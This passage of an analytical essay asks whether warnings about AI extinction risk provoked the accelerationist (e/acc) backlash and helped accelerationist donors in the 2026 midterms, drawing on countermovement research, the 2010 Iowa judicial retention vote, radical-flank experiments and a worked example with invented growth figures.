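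Observers disagreed about how much this affected votes. An NBC exit poll that Gage cited found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hashim thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. People often tell pollsters that an issue is important when it would not have changed their vote, so Hashim's more modest estimate seems safer.

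Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were "boosters". Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, so this is weak evidence unless it is compared with the share of boosters among those who kept their seats.

The events of 2026 count against the idea that warning about AI's dangers strengthens accelerationists overall. The warnings spread more widely than ever, and accelerationists lost elections and some of their influence over the president. But too much else changed to attribute those defeats to the warnings. Accelerationists might have lost by more without "doomers" to raise money against, or by less if nobody had mentioned extinction.

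Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics even before the vote because of opposition from both parties. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and said it was preparing for 2028. Fewer people may have used the movement's name in 2026 than in 2023, when it had a nightclub party and some Twitter profiles, but its richest supporters now had a permanent campaign organisation.

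## What the timeline implies about backlash as a cost of alarm

Opposition to AI safety is a cost of the alarm only if it would not have existed without the alarm. Suppose an investor gives $1 million to defeat a safety bill and would have given $900,000 even if nobody had warned about extinction. Only the extra $100,000 is backlash against the alarm, and the other $900,000 is a response to the bill itself.

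The extra opposition also has to harm safety advocates. One donor who helps defeat a law may harm them far more than ten thousand new e/acc followers who post memes and change no votes, so even an exact count of the movement's members would not measure the harm.

Advocates then have to weigh that harm against whatever the alarm achieved. Biden's order and SB 1047 both came within a year of the pause letter, and the alarm probably helped bring them about. But ChatGPT might have led politicians to regulate AI anyway, so the claim that alarm caused these measures should meet the same standard of proof as the claim that it caused the opposition.

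The cost of backlash also depends on what the advocates would otherwise have done. Someone deciding whether to sign an open letter could usually sign a milder one instead, so the relevant cost is any extra backlash the stronger letter would provoke.

### When countermovements form

Sociologists use the term "countermovement" for a movement that organises against another movement. In a 1996 article, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg gave three conditions that help a countermovement form: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies.

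In May 2022 AI safety met these conditions only weakly. It had rich donors and sympathisers inside AI companies, but hardly anyone was proposing laws that would stop an engineer from training a model, and e/acc's founders had no powerful friends. By the end of 2023 the heads of leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, and Biden had issued his executive order on AI. Developers of open-weight models had something to lose, and the accelerationists had Andreessen's support. The theory predicts a tiny countermovement in 2022 and a serious one a year or two later, which is roughly what happened. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the release of ChatGPT could have produced the same pattern.

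If the theory is right, safety advocates can't avoid opposition just by sounding less alarmed. An advocate who never mentioned extinction but quietly persuaded officials to draft a strict licensing law would still meet all three conditions. Advocates who succeed would therefore face some opposition.

The American conflict over abortion shows that a countermovement can exist before the event that makes it powerful. Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* reports that opponents of abortion were organising before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. They were reacting to reforms in several states and to the first freestanding abortion clinic, which opened in New York in 1970, and they could use the infrastructure of the Catholic Church. After *Roe* energised them, they sought a constitutional amendment from Congress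 and, when that failed, fought in state legislatures, in the courts and outside clinics for almost fifty years.

E/acc's existence in 2022 doesn't show that the 2023 alarm had no effect on it, just as the events of 1970 don't show that *Roe* had no effect on the movement against abortion. But the comparison can't show that the alarm's effect was large. *Roe* changed the law throughout the country in a day, whereas the pause letter changed no laws. Staggenborg's evidence is also historical, so it gives no estimate of how big the movement against abortion would have become without *Roe*.

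Backlash works in both directions. The Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe* in 2022 gave supporters of abortion rights a strong reason to organise, and polls showed growing support for legal abortion. Accelerationists may have provoked a similar backlash, since they won much of what they wanted from Washington in 2025 and faced better-funded opponents in 2026.

Staggenborg also gives a reason to be cautious about movement leaders' claims of threat. When the Supreme Court upheld the core of *Roe* in 1992 but allowed some restrictions, both sides eagerly declared that they had lost, no doubt because they knew that a threat brings in supporters. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) similarly argues that protest mobilises voters on the other side when opposing organisations present the protesters' possible victory as a threat. E/acc's leaders likewise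 had a reason to make AI regulation sound closer and harsher than it was, so their complaints about it are better evidence of how they recruited than of what originally motivated them.

### Public opinion and six donations in Iowa

The best-known experiments on backlash are about gay rights. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defined backlash as a "large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion" against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. Many people had warned that court victories for gay couples would provoke such a shift.

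*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) tested this with 2,402 people recruited online over twelve days. Each person read one of four news stories, chosen at random. One reported that a state court had legalised gay marriage, another that the state legislature had, and a third described a gay pride parade. The fourth, about gun control, served as a comparison. Participants then answered questions about gay marriage, how much the issue mattered to them, and how warmly they felt towards gay people.

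Neither the participants as a whole nor evangelical Christians became more hostile after reading about gay rights. The stories were invented, so people might not have taken them seriously. But in June 2013 the Supreme Court decided two real cases in favour of gay couples, and the researchers surveyed a new sample in the following days and again found no backlash. A survey taken so soon could miss resentment that builds slowly, though the researchers also checked other survey data and found nothing that overturned the result.

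These findings make it less likely that warnings about AI turned the general public against AI safety, and polling on SB 1047 also suggests they didn't. But e/acc was never a large part of the public. Bishin and colleagues wondered whether backlash might occur among elites or interest groups, where their experiments couldn't detect it.

*Elite Mobilization* (2019) examines an Iowa election whose result newspapers called a backlash. The state's Supreme Court had legalised gay marriage in 2009, which only about 27% of Iowans supported. The following year, three of its justices came up for a vote on whether to keep their jobs, and all three lost. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote in the 48 years the state had held them.

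The campaign against the judges received $990,851 in six contributions, and only about 18% of the money came from within Iowa. If ordinary Iowans had risen up against the judges, many of them should have given small amounts. In the same year, the Republican challenger for governor had 13,995 donors, who gave an average of $630.

The campaign worked mainly by getting existing opponents to vote. The judges' names were on the back of the ballot, and in 2002 about 405,000 people who voted for governor skipped the vote on a justice who later lost. In 2010, advertisements and automated phone calls told religious conservatives to turn the ballot over. The gap fell to about 149,000, and participation rose most in counties with many evangelicals. Support for gay marriage was rising at the time and reached about 36% by March 2011.

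The researchers concluded that this was "elite mobilization", in which leaders activate people who already agree with them, rather than backlash. Their book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, makes the same case at greater length. That seems right as a description of public opinion, but the judges still lost their jobs, and probably would have kept them without the ruling. The broader definition used here counts any extra opposition, so by that definition the ruling did have a cost, even though it changed hardly anyone's mind.

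Iowa is the closest match to accelerationist politics among these cases, because Leading the Future also got much of its money from a few wealthy donors. It shows that a small group can do real damage while public opinion moves the other way. But it is only one election, and the Iowa donors may have wanted to attack liberal judges for other reasons. The same doubt applies to AI, where investors had money at stake whether or not anyone talked about extinction.

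### Do radicals hurt moderates?

Some safety advocates blame the backlash on their most extreme colleagues. They think people might have accepted modest rules for AI if Yudkowsky had not written about bombing data centres. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it discredits moderates by association or makes them look more reasonable.

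*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, the first about animal rights and the second about the climate. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's demands and methods separately and kept the description of the moderate group the same.

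In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the moderates was 73.2 when the first group was violent and 69.3 when it was peaceful. People were also more willing to act for the moderates when the first group was violent (53.1, compared with 48.9).

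The effect on support was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants apparently saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. But extreme methods reduced support for the group that used them.

In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to all use of animals for food instead of better conditions on farms. But extreme demands made no clear difference to support for the moderates in either experiment.

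Yudkowsky made an extreme demand by an ordinary method, a magazine article. If the results carry over, the article should have hurt his own reputation and had little effect on the signatories of the pause letter. But some of the radicals in the animal rights experiment advocated violence, which the researchers counted as a radical method. If readers thought Yudkowsky was advocating violence too, they might have reacted to him as the participants did to those activists, and the moderates could even have benefited.

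There are also good reasons to doubt that the experiments apply to the AI debate. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were the same, and Simpson and colleagues warned that leaders of a countermovement might do so and cancel the benefit. Andreessen did something like this when he presented airstrikes as part of the doomers' position. The experiments also measured how the public felt about the moderates, not how hard opponents fought, so a four-point gain among the public could easily occur even if a few investors were furious.

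*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, had less encouraging results. It reports one study with 485 people about a British university's cuts to sustainable catering and another with 455 people about fracking in the United States. Radicals increased support for the moderates only in the British study, and in the American one they lost support themselves.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme methods lowered support for the cause as well, because people identified less with the movement. The researchers counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme method, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property, so this result may be more relevant to AI warnings than the stone-throwing is. However, Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for broader goals such as climate policy. The evidence on radical flanks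 is too mixed to show whether Yudkowsky harmed or helped the moderates.

### A worked example with invented numbers

No good data exist on e/acc's membership. If they did, someone might try to measure the backlash by comparing growth before and after the pause letter. Invented numbers can show what this comparison would and wouldn't prove.

Suppose 10,000 people called themselves e/acc at the end of March 2023, and that the number had been growing by 10% a month. Six months later there were 30,000. If growth had continued at the old rate, there would have been

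10,000 × 1.1⁶ ≈ 17,700

supporters, so about 12,300 people joined in excess of the trend.

Excitement about new AI products, rather than backlash against the letter, could account for some or all of those 12,300 people. During the same six months, millions of people were trying ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 just two weeks before the letter. If the products and the letter could only have added supporters, the letter added somewhere between zero and 12,300, and we can't tell from this calculation where in that range the number falls.

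Even the upper limit depends on assuming that e/acc would otherwise have kept growing by 10% a month. Here is how the excess changes with that assumption:

| Monthly growth without any new cause | Expected supporters after six months | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13,400 | 16,600 |
| 10% | 17,700 | 12,300 |
| 15% | 23,100 | 6,900 |
| 20% | 29,900 | 100 |

Internet fads often slow down by themselves, which would make growth of 5% a month plausible and the letter's possible effect larger. If the movement had been growing by 20% a month, that trend alone would account for almost all of its later growth. The surviving evidence from before the letter is a handful of tweets and their like counts, which is too little to tell which rate is right.

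The causes may also have worked together. Suppose the excess of 12,300 is right, and that ChatGPT alone would have brought in 5,000 of those people and the letter alone 3,000. The other 4,300 joined only because they both liked the chatbot and heard that somebody wanted to stop its successors. Without the letter, e/acc would have had 7,300 fewer supporters, and without ChatGPT's success, 9,300 fewer. These figures add up to more than 12,300 because both include the 4,300 people who needed both causes. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the excess between ChatGPT and the letter, but the backlash from the letter is still the 7,300 people who would not have joined without it.

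The 10% growth that the calculation treats as normal may partly reflect warnings from before the letter, such as Yudkowsky's appearance on Bankless in February 2023. If so, subtracting the trend removes part of the effect of alarm, and the excess could understate the effect of alarm in general even if it overstates the effect of the letter.

Daily counts would help a little, since a jump on 15 March would suggest that GPT-4 was the cause, and a jump on 30 March would suggest that the letter was. It would have helped more to ask new members why they had joined at the time, because they have since had years to rethink what e/acc was about, which makes their answers now less reliable.

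### Coming first and growing afterwards

The pause letter can't be defended simply by pointing out that e/acc came first, because the alarm could still have caused a backlash. The alarm also included earlier warnings, which e/acc's founders were mocking. The 2023 warnings may then have made e/acc larger, richer or better organised than it would otherwise have been. It is hard to believe they didn't, since Andreessen said that demands for regulation had pushed him to write his June 2023 essay. The warnings may also have provoked people outside e/acc, including the companies and investors who fought SB 1047.

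The letter didn't create e/acc, but that is a weak defence of it. Almost all the harm e/acc could do to AI safety came later, when the movement had money and famous supporters, so any large harm from the backlash must date from that period.

Critics of the letter make the opposite mistake when they conclude that the alarm caused e/acc's growth because the growth came afterwards. They would need to show that growth sped up after the warnings and that nothing else sped it up. The second is almost impossible to show because ChatGPT could also have done so. Supporters' own reasons for joining could provide the missing evidence, but Andreessen is the only major supporter who clearly cited the warnings as a reason.

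If the alarm prompted Andreessen to write his essay, and the essay attracted people who had never read the pause letter, those people also count towards the cost of the alarm. Pandey, who discovered e/acc at about that time, might be one of them. But Andreessen disliked AI safety before the letter, so he might have written something similar later that year without it. In that case, the alarm only brought his followers in a few months early, which is a much smaller cost.

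### Quieter messages and latent opposition

Another defence of the 2023 warnings is that the founders of effective accelerationism were reacting to the earlier alarm, which was quiet, so quieter messages in 2023 would not have prevented opposition.

The earlier alarm was quiet in the sense that few people heard it, but some of it was extreme. Bayeslord was objecting to the ideas of melting GPUs and building a global panopticon, and Verdon to writing that had left friends in despair. Their reaction shows that extreme ideas can provoke people even when they appear in chat logs and philosophy papers, but not that mild ideas would have provoked them too. Showing that would require a comparable case in which researchers gave moderate warnings, asked for modest rules and met the same hostility. Biden's mild order comes close, but it came after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article.

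A stronger version of this defence is that thousands of people discuss AI safety, no one is in charge of them, and opponents can quote whoever is most frightening. If one long chat log was enough to give e/acc's founders a slogan, no individual author could have prevented the reaction by being careful. This would excuse most safety advocates, but it leaves open whether a milder community would have had fewer enemies. It also applies only to the founders, who cared about philosophy. The donors and companies that mattered in 2024 had more practical objections and may have cared more about a proposal's details than its tone.

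People who think the conflict was inevitable say that the opposition already existed and the alarm only revealed it. The founders' beliefs about markets and regulation certainly predated the alarm.

But latent opposition does no harm until somebody acts on it. Iowa's religious conservatives opposed gay marriage long before 2010, but the judges were safe until those voters turned over their ballots to vote against them. For the alarm to have "only revealed" the opposition, the same people would have had to act at about the same time, and with about as much effort, without it. Ngo doubted that they would have.

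The latency argument is strongest for large companies such as Meta and Google, which would probably have opposed compulsory audits anyway. It is weaker for investors who had no reason to think about AI policy until someone told them that doomers were coming for their companies. If any serious proposal would have provoked the same opponents, then the backlash results from regulating AI rather than from alarm, and advocates of even the mildest law should expect it.

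Suppose the alarm made accelerationists organise in 2023 instead of 2026. They would have had three extra years to raise money and build relationships in government, but their opponents would also have had three extra years to learn how they campaign. Provoking opponents early is probably a net disadvantage for a movement that expects its evidence to improve, since it would have had a stronger case later. The disadvantage is smaller for people who think there may be no later chance to make that case.

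### The charge that warnings sped up AI

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) accused safety advocates of inspiring some of their audience to build superintelligent AI by teaching people that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. This is a more serious accusation than that they created enemies.

His evidence is mostly about the founding of the leading AI companies. Peter Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event, and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, directed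 $30 million to OpenAI. In 2021 people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment.

Landau-Taylor also wrote that in 2013 he warned two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, that publicity might start an arms race. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits of publicity would outweigh the risk. This is one man's memory of a private conversation, but it fits how Musk and Altman responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by helping to found OpenAI.

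The charge is serious, but it isn't about backlash, because the founders of these companies accepted a large part of the warnings that accelerationists rejected. They became persuaded that AI could be immensely powerful and dangerous, and concluded that they had better build it before somebody less careful did, which is not what most of the people giving the warnings wanted.

An advocate who fears backlash can soften the tone, ask for less, or avoid seeming to seek power. None of that would have stopped a reader who found the argument convincing and wanted to be the first to build advanced AI. A calm, well-argued book might be worse than an angry article, because ambitious people are more likely to believe it.

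Landau-Taylor expected the pattern to repeat with governments. He argued that if advocates convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, it will fund military research, as it has with every powerful technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt. "Every" is too strong, since the United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, though only after running it for more than twenty years. Governments can regulate companies while funding military research, so the safety rules that have appeared since 2023 don't refute him.

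Landau-Taylor also denied that slowing AI would achieve anything, which would leave advocates of a slowdown with no benefit to weigh against these drawbacks. He argued that American institutions are getting worse, so a delay might leave the most important decisions to less competent people. But many safety researchers want more time mainly for technical work on alignment, and technical results tend to accumulate even while governments decline. His objection is therefore strong only against people who expected the extra years to produce wiser politicians.

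His main charge needs the same counterfactual test as the claims about e/acc. DeepMind might have found other investors, and large technology companies were already putting money into machine learning. If those companies would have built similar systems a year or two later, the alarm only sped AI up by that much and is not responsible for everything the laboratories have done since. The same warnings may also have produced a political ally for the safety movement in Anthropic, which competes in the AI race but helped fund the network that opposed Leading the Future in 2026.

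If Landau-Taylor is even partly right, though, it is harder to treat ChatGPT and alarm as competing explanations for e/acc's growth. Warnings about AI helped inspire OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. The earlier alarm could therefore have enlarged e/acc without annoying anyone, by helping to create the product that made people excited about AI. That growth in opposition would count as a cost of the earlier alarm only if no other company would have released a similar chatbot at about the same time.
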